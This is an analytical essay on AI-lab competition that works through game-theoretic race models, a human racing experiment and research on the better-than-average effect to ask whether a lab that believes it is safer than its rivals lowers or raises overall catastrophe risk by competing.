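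A group could also agree on who decides. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out in their 2013 draft that even leaving the decision to the tallest person would remove the curse, although they thought people were unlikely to adopt such a rule. With ten founders who are no safer than the rival, the rule would cut the chance of a mistaken entry from 50% back to 6.7%.

### Where the two beliefs part

A plain optimist and a safety-motivated founder may build the same lab, hire the same people and work at the same speed. But because their reasons differ, they should react differently to certain kinds of news. The table also includes a purely commercial lab. The safety-motivated lab in the table builds only because it believes it is safer than its rivals. It considers the absolute risk too high to justify building if nobody else would.

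| News | Plain optimist | Safety-motivated lab | Purely commercial lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute risk is higher than thought | Stops if the risk passes its cutoff | Continues unless its safety gap shrinks | Continues unless the danger threatens its profits |
| Rivals offer a credible stop | Declines | Accepts | Accepts only if stopping pays |
| Rivals become safer | Continues with more confidence | Eases off, leaves or helps a rival | Continues, and copies them if customers care |
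| Its own lead grows | Keeps going | Spends the lead on safety | Does whatever earns most |

#### The absolute risk is higher than thought

If the risks from both labs rise by the same amount, the safety gap between them does not change. But extra care might reduce risk by a fixed proportion, in which case it removes more risk when the technology is more dangerous.

Odds are a convenient way to show this. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 30% risk has odds of 3 to 7 and a 20% risk has odds of 1 to 4, so going from 30% to 20% cuts the odds by about 42%. Suppose the founder's lab always cuts the odds by this same proportion, however dangerous AI turns out to be, and that *w* stays at 40% and *d* at three points.

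| Risk if the rival leads | Risk if one's own lab leads | Safety gap | Effect of joining on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2 points | Up 2.2 points |
| 30% | 20% | 10 points | Down 1.0 point |
| 60% | 47% | 13 points | Down 2.3 points |
| 95% | 92% | 3 points | Up 1.7 points |

This founder should join if the risk under the rival is between about 21% and 87%. Below that range, the risk is too low for their extra care to make up for the hurry, and above it, the care hardly helps. Learning that AI is riskier than they thought could therefore persuade such a founder to start a lab they would not otherwise have started. A plain optimist with a 10% cutoff would build in the first row of the table and refuse in the other three.

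The result depends on *d* staying the same. If hurrying also becomes more harmful as AI becomes more dangerous, so that *d* doubles to six points when the rival's risk doubles to 60%, joining raises the total slightly. A founder who cites new evidence of danger as a reason to keep building therefore needs to explain why the greater danger makes their own care more valuable without making haste more harmful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that weigh profits against the chance of surviving. In that model, greater danger favours slowing down together over racing.

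#### Rivals offer a credible stop

If every rival will really stop, the founder is now comparing a 20% risk with whatever risk remains if nobody builds, rather than with a 30% risk. A founder whose cutoff is 10% should take the offer, because they accepted the 20% only to avoid something worse. A plain optimist should turn it down, because they think building is better than nobody building.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for governments. In its model, a country has one threshold for pausing if its rival also pauses and another for pausing while its rival races. Someone's refusal to stop alone is therefore weak evidence about whether they would stop if their rivals did too.

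A commercial lab would do best if its rivals stopped and it secretly carried on, so its answer to a proposed stop depends on inspections and penalties. It might sincerely accept a binding stop that saved it money and protected its market share. A plain optimist might also accept a short pause if it made AI safer with few drawbacks. Refusing is therefore more informative than accepting. If a lab says it builds only because others will, it has trouble explaining why it turned down a stop it believed would hold. But it can always say it didn't believe the offer, and a lab that distrusts its rivals can easily say this sincerely.

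#### Rivals become safer

Suppose the rival improves and the risk under it falls from 30% to 22%. The safety gap shrinks to two points, and joining would now remove only 0.8 points of risk while adding three. A safety-motivated founder who has not yet started should welcome the news and stay out. A plain optimist would have more reason to build, because AI in general is now safer.

A lab that already exists faces a slightly different question, because leaving may not undo the hurry it caused. Investors have already put money into its competitors, and other labs have learned from its results. Suppose the safety gap is five points, so the lab removes two points of risk by competing. The hurry it caused added three points, so founding the lab was a mistake. But if leaving would remove only one of those three points, the lab should stay. A lab could also use this reasoning to carry on indefinitely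 without admitting the original mistake.

#### The lab's own lead grows

A longer lead raises the lab's chance of finishing first, which strengthens its case for being in the race. It should also make the lab slow down. Suppose another month of safety work would cut the risk under the lab from 20% to 19.5%. In a close race, the month might lower the lab's chance of finishing first from 40% to 35%, and the total risk would rise by about 0.3 percentage points because the less careful rival would win more often. With a comfortable lead, the month might lower that chance only from 90% to 89%, and the total risk would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, so a safety-motivated lab should take the month.

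In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a frontrunner that fears catastrophe may pause even while a weaker rival races. A plain optimist has no such reason to wait, because they already think the technology is safe enough. A commercial lab's reaction is hard to predict, because it might slow down to save money or speed up to shut out competitors.

By the same arithmetic, each point of lead lost in a close race adds more risk the worse the rival is. If the founder thinks the rival would bring a 50% risk instead of 30%, the month of safety work in the close race appears to raise total risk by about 1.3 points instead of 0.3. The more a lab distrusts its rivals, the less time it can justify spending on its own safety, even though its safety was the reason for wanting it to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry about governments, whose officials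 might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Why several labs cannot all be the safest

Nielsen jokes in *How AI Labs Proliferate* that there are 14 competing AI labs until some people decide that none of them can be trusted with superintelligence, after which there are 15. For any two labs, the amount by which the first is safer than the second and the amount by which the second is safer than the first must add up to zero. If each lab believes it is ten points safer than the other, their errors must add up to 20 points, whatever the true gap is.

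The same holds for larger groups. If every lab believes it is ten points safer than the average of the others, the labs overestimate their gaps by ten points on average. This can be shown without testing any models, but it does not identify which labs are mistaken. Most of them could be right. If four labs each carry a 20% risk and a fifth carries 60%, each of the four is ten points safer than the average of the others, and the fifth is 40 points less safe.

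Those four labs have a good reason to keep the fifth from leading, but no safety reason to race one another. Founders can easily miss this because each compares their own lab with the worst competitor, even though a new lab also takes the lead from careful competitors.

In the earlier example, the rival had a 30% risk and the careful lab a 20% risk, and the careful lab's entry lowered the total to 29%. Now a second careful lab joins, also with a 20% risk. It has a 30% chance of leading, taken from the other two in proportion to their own chances, and it adds another three points of risk by hurrying everyone. Not counting the risk from hurrying, the average risk under the two existing labs is 26%, six points above the new lab's. The new lab's entry therefore removes 1.8 points of risk (30% of six) and adds three, so the total rises to 30.2%, slightly above the 30% before either careful lab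 existed. The second founder was still right that their lab was safer than the original rival, by the same ten points as the first founder's.

### When the model fails

#### Entry adds a lot of danger

In the worked example, joining helps only if *d* is below four points. Nobody has measured *d*, and it may be much larger. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The third lab adds 22 points, so with a one-in-three chance of leading, it would need to be 66 points safer than the other two to offset that, which is impossible when the risk starts at 53%. The fourth lab adds six points, and the fifth adds nothing because four labs are already racing as hard as they can.

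These figures rest on assumed inputs and treat all labs as equally safe, so they are not estimates of what any real lab did. They suggest that *d* depends on when a lab enters. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) finds an even sharper pattern, in which a single developer is fairly careful, two competitors can be extremely reckless, and further competitors make everyone less reckless because a small advantage is then less likely to decide who wins. If that is right, the founder who turns a monopoly into a race does the most damage, and later founders may do little harm or even help.

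#### The leader is not the only danger

The model also assumes that only the leading lab's AI can cause a catastrophe, but the second lab to finish could cause one too. If both labs finish and their 20% and 30% risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 44%, compared with 30% if the careful lab had stayed out. Leading then helps only if the leader can use its position to stop the other lab or protect people from its AI. The argument for a safer lab therefore often depends on what the lab would do after winning, which founders have described less fully than their reasons for competing.

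#### Rivals respond

So far the rival's risk has stayed at 30% after the new lab enters. If competition makes the rival cut corners and its risk rises to 32%, the total risk becomes 30.2%, which cancels the benefit of entering. The new lab may cut corners too. If its own risk rises from 20% to 23%, that alone also brings the total to 30.2%.

In Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor determines the chance of catastrophe, so a more careful one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions. In every stable outcome where nobody randomises, all the competitors end up equally reckless, even though some care more than others about avoiding catastrophe.

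Rivals could also respond well, by copying the new lab's precautions. If their risk falls to 27% as a result, the total risk after entry drops to 27.2%, which is lower than in the original calculation. This is the race to the top in the model's terms. Some of the improvement may be lost, though. When Gan makes safety research more productive in the model, the labs respond by racing faster, which removes about a quarter to a third of the benefit.

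#### Entry makes the prediction come true

The most fragile assumption is that the rival will succeed anyway. Suppose that if the founder stays out, someone else builds the AI with probability *q*. The risk of staying out is then *q* × 30%, while the risk of joining is still 29%, so joining lowers the risk only if *q* is above about 97%. If nobody builds the AI, the world also misses its benefits. Counting those benefits lowers the threshold only to 95% for a founder who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, so believing that someone else will probably build it isn't enough to justify joining.

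Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument, mainly about states, in *Against racing to AGI*. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who would race whatever happens, because they think no real opponent is like that. Racing also changes what the opponent expects and may convince them that they have to race too, so a prediction that they will race can be self-fulfilling.

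Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, shows how two players can get stuck this way even if neither thinks it is the safer one. Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gains a player 1 but does an expected 1.5 of damage to each player. Suppose a second attempt adds no further damage. If the opponent starts, a player loses 1.5 by holding back and only 0.5 by starting too, so it does better to start. If the opponent holds back, the player gets 0 by holding back and loses 0.5 by starting, so it does better to hold back. The outcome is therefore stable if both start or if neither does. If a second attempt instead does as much damage as the first, each player should hold back whatever the other does. In this game, the argument that "they will do it anyway" therefore justifies building only if the other player really will build and a second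 attempt adds little danger.

Conitzer compares the players to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable, each lighting candles because the other does. They might have got into the habit when the candles were tiny and kept it up when only large ones were on sale. AI labs could have drifted into a race in the same way, by applying expectations from less dangerous systems to more dangerous ones.

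A founder may find it hard to notice this mistake afterwards. Suppose the chance that anyone would have built the AI without them was really 60%, and joining raised the risk from 18% to 29%. Once they join, the rival responds by pressing ahead, so the founder's prediction seems correct.

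## What published race models and one experiment imply about a safer competitor

The labs in the worked example had fixed levels of risk, apart from a few adjustments. In published models of AI races, labs choose how careful to be, knowing that their rivals are choosing too. The usual method is to look for an equilibrium, where no lab could do better by changing only its own choice. Most labs in these models are ordinary profit-seekers, but several models include something close to the belief that a rival is less safe.

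### Disliking a rival's victory

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by skimping on precautions. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with the "enmity" between them, meaning how much each team dislikes the idea of another team winning. Both matter more when the race depends more on risk-taking than on skill.

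A simplified race between two teams shows how enmity works. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 100%, the chance that its AI avoids disaster if it finishes first. A team gains one point of speed for each point of safety it gives up. One team starts 20 points ahead, so the other can overtake it only by being more than 20 points less safe. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity.

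Suppose the leader chooses 80% safety. A follower with an enmity of 0.1 values staying behind at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and overtaking at just under 0.60, so it stays behind. If its enmity is 0.5, staying behind is worth only 0.40, so it overtakes. To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking. The most safety it can keep is its lead divided by the follower's enmity.

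| Follower's enmity | Most safety the leader can keep | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 (a rival's win is as bad as a disaster) | 20% | 80% |

Enmity is a preference, but the belief that one's own lab is safer can have the same effect. Suppose the follower feels no enmity toward the leader, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader's AI will go wrong in some way that its precautions miss. If the leader's visible safety is 40%, the follower puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A follower with an enmity of 0.5 and no such belief would value the leader's victory at the same 20%, so both would make the same choices.

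In this example, the leader always wins, but it takes far fewer precautions than it would have against a rival that trusted it. A safety-motivated lab in second place could therefore make the leader more dangerous just by being ready to overtake it. To actually overtake, the second lab would also have to become less careful than the lab it distrusts.

*Racing to the precipice* also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. One plausible reason is that a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how many precautions it must drop to catch up.

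### Helping the more careful lab

If one lab is more careful than another, it seems obvious that outsiders should help it win. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, tested this idea in a model where labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lab that spends *X*ₚ on performance and *X*ₛ on safety gets

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚᵝ and *s* = *A* · *X*ₛᵅ · *p*⁻ᶿ.

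Here *p* is performance, and a lab's chance of winning, *q*, is its share of all the labs' performance. The odds that its AI causes no disaster are *s*, so the probability of that, σ, is *s*/(1 + *s*). The exponent θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, lab *i* expects to earn

σᵢ*q*ᵢ − (1 − Σσⱼ*q*ⱼ)*d*ᵢ − *r*(*X*ₛ + *X*ₚ).

The first term is the lab's chance of winning safely. The second is the chance of a disaster from any lab, multiplied by the harm it would do to this lab. The last is the lab's spending on computing power at price *r*.

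Jensen and colleagues call a lab safety-conscious if it believes that *A* is low, meaning that a given amount of safety work gives little protection. Suppose *A* is really 10, α is 0.5 and performance is 1. A lab that knows this can spend 0.04 on safety and get 2 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or a 67% chance. A lab that thinks *A* is 40 expects the same odds from a sixteenth of that spending, but its real odds would be 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

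In the model, one lab then got cheaper computing power, as favoured partners do from cloud companies. When the labs disagreed strongly enough about *A*, helping the more safety-conscious one did more for overall safety than helping the other. When that lab was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, helping it often made disaster more likely.

This can happen because helping one lab puts pressure on the other. Suppose a subsidy raises the careful lab's chance of winning from 50% to 60% while its safety stays at 80%, and the rival lowers its own safety by two percentage points to keep up.

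| Rival's safety | Overall safety if only the winner's AI can fail | Overall safety if either lab's AI can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 76%, falling to 74% | 78%, falling to 77.6% | 60.8%, falling to 59.2% |
| 40%, falling to 38% | 60%, rising to 63.2% | 32%, falling to 30.4% |

In the first row, the labs are so similar in safety that it hardly matters which one wins, and the harm from the rival's corner-cutting outweighs the benefit of the careful lab winning more often. In the second row, the careful lab is so much safer that its extra wins more than make up for the rival's corner-cutting. As with the entry condition, a safer lab helps only if the difference in safety is large.

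The last column shows why the result depends on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found that their rule about helping the safety-conscious lab no longer held when the losing lab's AI was dangerous too.

Why the lab is careful also matters. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues define the more safety-conscious lab as the one that thinks a disaster would be worse, which is closer to how founders talk. In many of their cases, helping the *less* worried lab was then better. A worried lab that falls behind won't give up much safety to catch up, but a less worried one will, so giving the less worried lab a lead removes its reason to do so. All these labs still want to win for their own benefit, and Jensen and colleagues exempt a lab that cares only about safety from this finding.

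In this model, a large enough subsidy to any single lab makes disaster very unlikely, because no other lab can compete and the subsidized lab can spend freely on safety. This holds even if the lab is fairly careless, which suggests that much of the safety comes from the lack of competition rather than the winner's character. The subsidy would not work if labs also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake. Jensen and colleagues found their results by solving the model for many sets of parameter values, not by proving them in general.

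### More labs, and promises to go slowly

A safety-motivated founder usually starts a new lab instead of helping an existing one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

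In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but makes it safer only if the number of firms is below a critical level. The new money that a founder could say a new lab brings therefore doesn't always make AGI safer. Above the critical level, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, and firms keep racing even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

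That gives another explanation for why founders warn about AI and build it anyway. A founder could do both while thinking that every lab, including their own, was equally dangerous. Doing both is therefore weak evidence that founders believe their own lab is safer, unless they also say so.

Polborn, however, finds that competitors beyond the second make everyone less reckless, a result that also appears in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025). Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a fourth or fifth lab adds danger, although both models imply that a monopolist's first rival does.

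Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also offer some support for the idea of a safer competitor. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. They think a cautious public project could have a similar effect and, in some cases, improve matters even though it adds a competitor.

But the lab has to commit to going slowly, and its rivals have to believe it. Anthropic's strategy depends on being at the frontier, which is almost the opposite commitment. A private lab also needs investors and customers, so its rivals have good reason to doubt that it would accept second place. If they doubt it, they have no reason to slow down, and the new lab is just another competitor.

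### Distrust without any mistake about the danger

Labs can also race because they doubt that anyone else would stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which keeps improving a technology until it decides to stop for good. The chance of disaster at any moment depends on how far the leading firm has got. Both firms know this chance exactly, and the danger ends once both have stopped. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

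The analysis begins with an imaginary firm that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. The firm overestimates the profit from continuing because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that will actually keep up. It stops only when the percentage gain in profit from a little more development falls below the added chance of disaster. For example, it would continue if another month raised profits by 3% and carried a 2% risk of disaster, but would stop if those figures were reversed.

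The two real firms don't make this mistake. If each knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops, they never go further than the imaginary firm would, because at that point either can stop knowing that its rival will notice and do the same. They also go at least as far as a firm whose only rival had never started. Competition makes the outcome more dangerous, but it doesn't make disaster certain. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, the lower limit is 1.9 units of development and the upper limit is 3.5, by which point the risk per unit of time has nearly doubled.

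Without trust, the outcome can be much worse. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that will never stop. The table shows what different outcomes are worth to a firm, in multiples of its current profit. It uses the paper's illustrative numbers and assumes that a firm takes two time units on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10.0 |
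| The rival stops, and the firm continues until it finds out | 5.5 |
| The firm stops, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Both firms would much rather stop together than race, but stopping first is risky. If a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is rational, stopping first is worth about 1.0 on average, less than the 1.2 from racing. At 20%, stopping first is worth slightly more than racing.

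Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational. With these numbers, if both firms put that chance below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both are in fact rational and would have stopped. Between about 9% and 17%, they might stop together immediately or never stop, because each would join an agreed stop but neither would go first. Above 17%, a firm can benefit from stopping first, and two rational firms are much less likely to race forever. At 50%, the chance that they do is at most about 4%.

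Neither firm has underestimated the danger, and they agree exactly on how large it is. Distrust alone is enough to produce the worst outcome.

The 9% threshold depends on how dangerous the technology is. It may look reassuringly low, because a firm would have to be more than 91% sure that its rival would never stop. If the disaster rate in the same formulas is 40% lower, however, the threshold rises to about 38% and the middle zone disappears. Racing is then less dangerous, so a firm needs more confidence that its rival will also stop before it will risk stopping first.

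This kind of distrust is also slightly different from believing that one's own lab is safer. A founder might think that a careless rival would join a pause, or that a careful one is determined to win. In the model, only the belief that the rival won't stop has this effect. In practice, a founder who thinks a rival doesn't take the danger seriously will probably also doubt that it would stop.

If firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, the firm that stops first benefits because its rival responds earlier. But a firm also loses less by continuing to race while it waits to see what its rival does. In the paper's example, where the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 (a probability of about 8%), faster news initially rules out stopping together, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels much faster.

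The model assumes that stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a technology stays dangerous after everyone stops developing it, a uniformly higher risk makes firms race for longer. The higher risk leaves firms with less of a future to protect, so they lose less from each further increase in risk. In that case, even firms that fully accept bad news about the danger might not slow down.

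### When slowing down can last

Labs can also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed whenever they like, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction of their top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research. In this model, pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research does.

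The outcome depends on four quantities. At full speed, a firm's development raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. The actual risk of disaster may rise as firms get further ahead of safety. The effective disaster rate, λ, is the constant rate that would give racing the same value as it has under that actual risk.

| Effective disaster rate | Equilibrium |
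|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| λ between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

If each unit of time is ten years, one of the paper's examples has α at 20% a year, β at 10% a year and safety advancing at half of full speed. The limits are then 5% and 10% a year. Below 5%, both firms find the extra growth from racing worth the risk. Above 10%, a firm that is level with safety prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between those rates, what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

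Suppose the disaster rate is 9% and the leading firm is one year ahead. If the leader races, its future is worth about 3.45 years of its current profits. If it slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, the value rises to about 3.70. If it slows down but the rival keeps racing, the value falls to about 3.40. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will follow.

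In this example, a lab sure that its rivals are reckless would race, while one that gave them modest credit would slow down, even if both labs agreed completely about the danger and the value of pacing. The paper's firms do not hold such mixed opinions, because in each equilibrium they correctly predict what the other will do. But the example shows that a little trust may be enough to start a slowdown, and that a lab could lose a lot by having less than that.

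Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Suppose each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival releases a model, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing too, but that won't remove the lead. The table gives the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing. It assumes the example's growth rates, a constant disaster rate whenever a firm is ahead of safety, and future profits discounted at 30% a year.

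| Yearly disaster rate | Longest delay at which pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None, because firms race anyway |
| 5.5% | About 5 months |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as the non-profit METR track it. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its precautions only once. A team can use what it knows about a rival to decide how much to skimp, but it can't respond later. When firms can respond to what they learn about each other, being watched gives them a reason to keep their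 word.

### What people did in a simulated race

Human behaviour may not match any of these equilibria. An older model, from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), gives a prediction to test. Players choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster, but players who choose it may lose everything. If it is 1.5 times as fast and winning matters much more than profits along the way, players should settle on unsafe development when its maximum risk is below about 78%. When that risk is between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone developed safely.

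In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar game online. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize.

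A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. Each group had a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, and a player's own risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. A player in the 60% group who played Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

The experiment confirmed neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, although the older model predicts that safe play should prevail at 90%. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later. After the first round, its players showed no statistically clear difference from the others once the analysis accounted for how the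 race was going.

Those null results led them to look at the course of each race. In 2,888 decisions by 338 people from 172 pairs, the clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In their fullest analysis, for a player who had chosen Safe in the previous round of a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

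The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). It also seems to have disappeared, or slightly reversed, for players who had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who had chosen Safe.

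Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't prove one player's choice caused the other's, since both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. They reproduced the broad differences between the groups with a model of four simple strategies, including copying the opponent's last move. But the best-fitting version included a lot of random behaviour, so it only modestly supports their explanation.

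The most relevant result for safety-motivated labs is that players' general attitude to risk predicted their choices less well than their opponent's last move did. A founder who dislikes risk might therefore take it when a rival does. But the players risked only their own earnings and could see exactly how careful their opponent had been, whereas founders put other people in danger and often have to guess how careful their rivals are.

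### Labs that misjudge their rivals

None of these models includes a player that wrongly distrusts its rivals. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, some labs misjudge how hard safety is, but every lab knows exactly what the others believe. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms' doubts about each other match the real chance that a rival will never stop. Their imaginary firm does misjudge its rival, but it is only a benchmark, and it expects too much restraint rather than too little.

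The two-team example suggests how much such a mistake could matter. Suppose the leader's AI has a 25% chance of failing in a way its precautions miss, but the follower estimates that chance at 50%. The follower's error reduces the safety the leader can keep from 80% to 40%, which raises the leader's risk of a visible failure from 20% to 60%.

The models also leave out much of what founders say in their own favour. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety research advances at a fixed pace that no firm can change, so a lab can't help by doing more of it. If work on frontier models sped up safety research, pacing would be easier to sustain, which would support one of Anthropic's main reasons for existing. The firms in the model care only about profit, and according to the paper, pacing would be easier if they also counted the harm to society. Cimpeanu and colleagues come closest to modelling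 influence. They find less unsafe development when a few players have many more connections than the rest, but those players are no more careful than the others.

Distrust may also be hard to correct once a race is under way. Suppose two firms would both stop if they trusted each other, but each wrongly gives the other only a 5% chance of being that kind of firm. With the numbers in the trust example, both race. A rational firm with so little trust behaves the same way as a firm that would never stop, so neither learns anything about the other by seeing it race. Each can still be 95% sure that its rival is reckless when the disaster happens.

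## Whether the belief is biased: experiments on self-comparison and accounts from lab staff

Two firms in that position are both wrong about each other. Psychologists have for decades measured a related mistake in ordinary people, who tend to rate themselves above others on desirable qualities that are hard to check. Nobody seems to have run those experiments inside an AI lab, but several people who have worked in one have described how staff think about rival labs.

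### The better-than-average effect

In a typical study, students rate how honest or hard-working they are compared with the average student. As a group they should come out about average, but most put themselves higher. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 124 articles covering 291 separate samples and more than 950,000 people. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the average person. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 78% of people think they are better than average.

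The effect varies a lot with what people are rating. The last column of the table shows each result as a share of people, again assuming a bell curve.

| What people rated | Effect, in standard deviations | Share who think they are above average |
|---|---|---|
| All qualities together | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 69% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |

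The last two rows come from only seven samples, but Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman, in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, found the same reversal when they repeated the original 1999 experiment with 756 people. People notice that they are bad at something like juggling or computer programming and forget that most others are too. The general figure for abilities is less certain. It fell from 0.51 to 0.09 under the harshest adjustment Zell and colleagues made for the possibility that journals had mostly published favourable results.

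People in these studies mostly believe their own ratings. They will bet money on being better than others, and paying them to judge themselves accurately doesn't remove the bias. But the bias is measured across groups, and some people who think they are above average are right. Zell and colleagues give the example of the tennis champion Serena Williams rating her own athletic ability. A lab that believes it is the most careful could be right, even if every other lab believes the same about itself.

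### Judging one's own morality

The effect is especially strong for moral qualities. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to work out how much of it is unreasonable. They analysed answers from 270 people recruited online, who rated themselves and the average person from 1 to 7 on 30 traits, ten each for morality, competence and sociability. The participants also rated how desirable each trait was. On average they gave themselves about 5.9 for honesty and the average person 4.4. For trustworthiness the figures were 6.1 and 4.3.

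Some of that gap could be reasonable. People know much more about themselves than about strangers, so a cautious guess about strangers should lie nearer the middle of the scale. But a person's own character is also evidence about other people's, especially if most people are alike. Tappin and McKay found that participants described their own moral traits very similarly, with a similarity of 0.85, where 1 would mean that each person's answers rose and fell exactly as the group's did. Someone who feels honest therefore has good reason to think most other people feel honest too.

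Participants' ratings of the average person rose by 0.21 points for each extra point of a trait's desirability. Dividing by 0.85 gives 0.25, the rate at which their ratings of themselves should have risen to be consistent with their view of others. Their self-ratings actually rose by 0.76 points. Reasonable caution about strangers therefore explains only 0.04 of the 0.55 difference between the two rates, and more than 90% of the difference is unjustified.

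By this measure, 90% of the participants inflated their moral qualities and 81% inflated their competence. Only half inflated their sociability, which is about what random error would produce.

"Unjustified" is a strong word for this result, because it fits only if one person's claim to be moral is as good as another's. Tappin and McKay also point out that a low opinion of strangers might be sensible, since trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than doubting an honest one. A lab could make the same argument for distrusting its rivals, although in several race models distrust is very harmful too. Tappin and McKay did not test how people who feel morally superior behave. Such people might try to live up to their opinion of themselves, or they might feel they have earned some leeway.

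### Which result fits an AI lab

"Our lab is more careful than theirs" is closer to a moral judgment than to a claim of skill. Carefulness is desirable, vague, under a person's own control and hard for outsiders to verify, and Zell and colleagues report that each of these conditions makes the better-than-average effect larger. But a lab that says it knows how to control a superintelligent AI is claiming an extremely hard ability, and people tend to underrate themselves at those.

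If both patterns carry over, lab staff should be sure that they are more conscientious than their rivals but doubt that they will succeed. A safety-motivated lab would then say that the absolute risk is high and that it is much safer than its rivals, even if it was no safer than they were. The effect for hard tasks alone could instead lead a lab to underrate its ability to control AI and conclude that it should help a rival.

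Both patterns can arise without vanity. Moore and Small (2007) explain them by the fact that people have better information about themselves than about others. A researcher who sees their own lab run thorough safety tests, but sees little of a rival's work, may reasonably guess that the rival's tests are more ordinary. If the rival's staff are in the same position, they will make the same guess about the researcher's lab. A simpler explanation, from Moore's *When good = better than average* (2007), is that people asked whether they are better than others tend to answer whether they are good. An employee who says "we are safer than they are" may partly mean "we take safety seriously".

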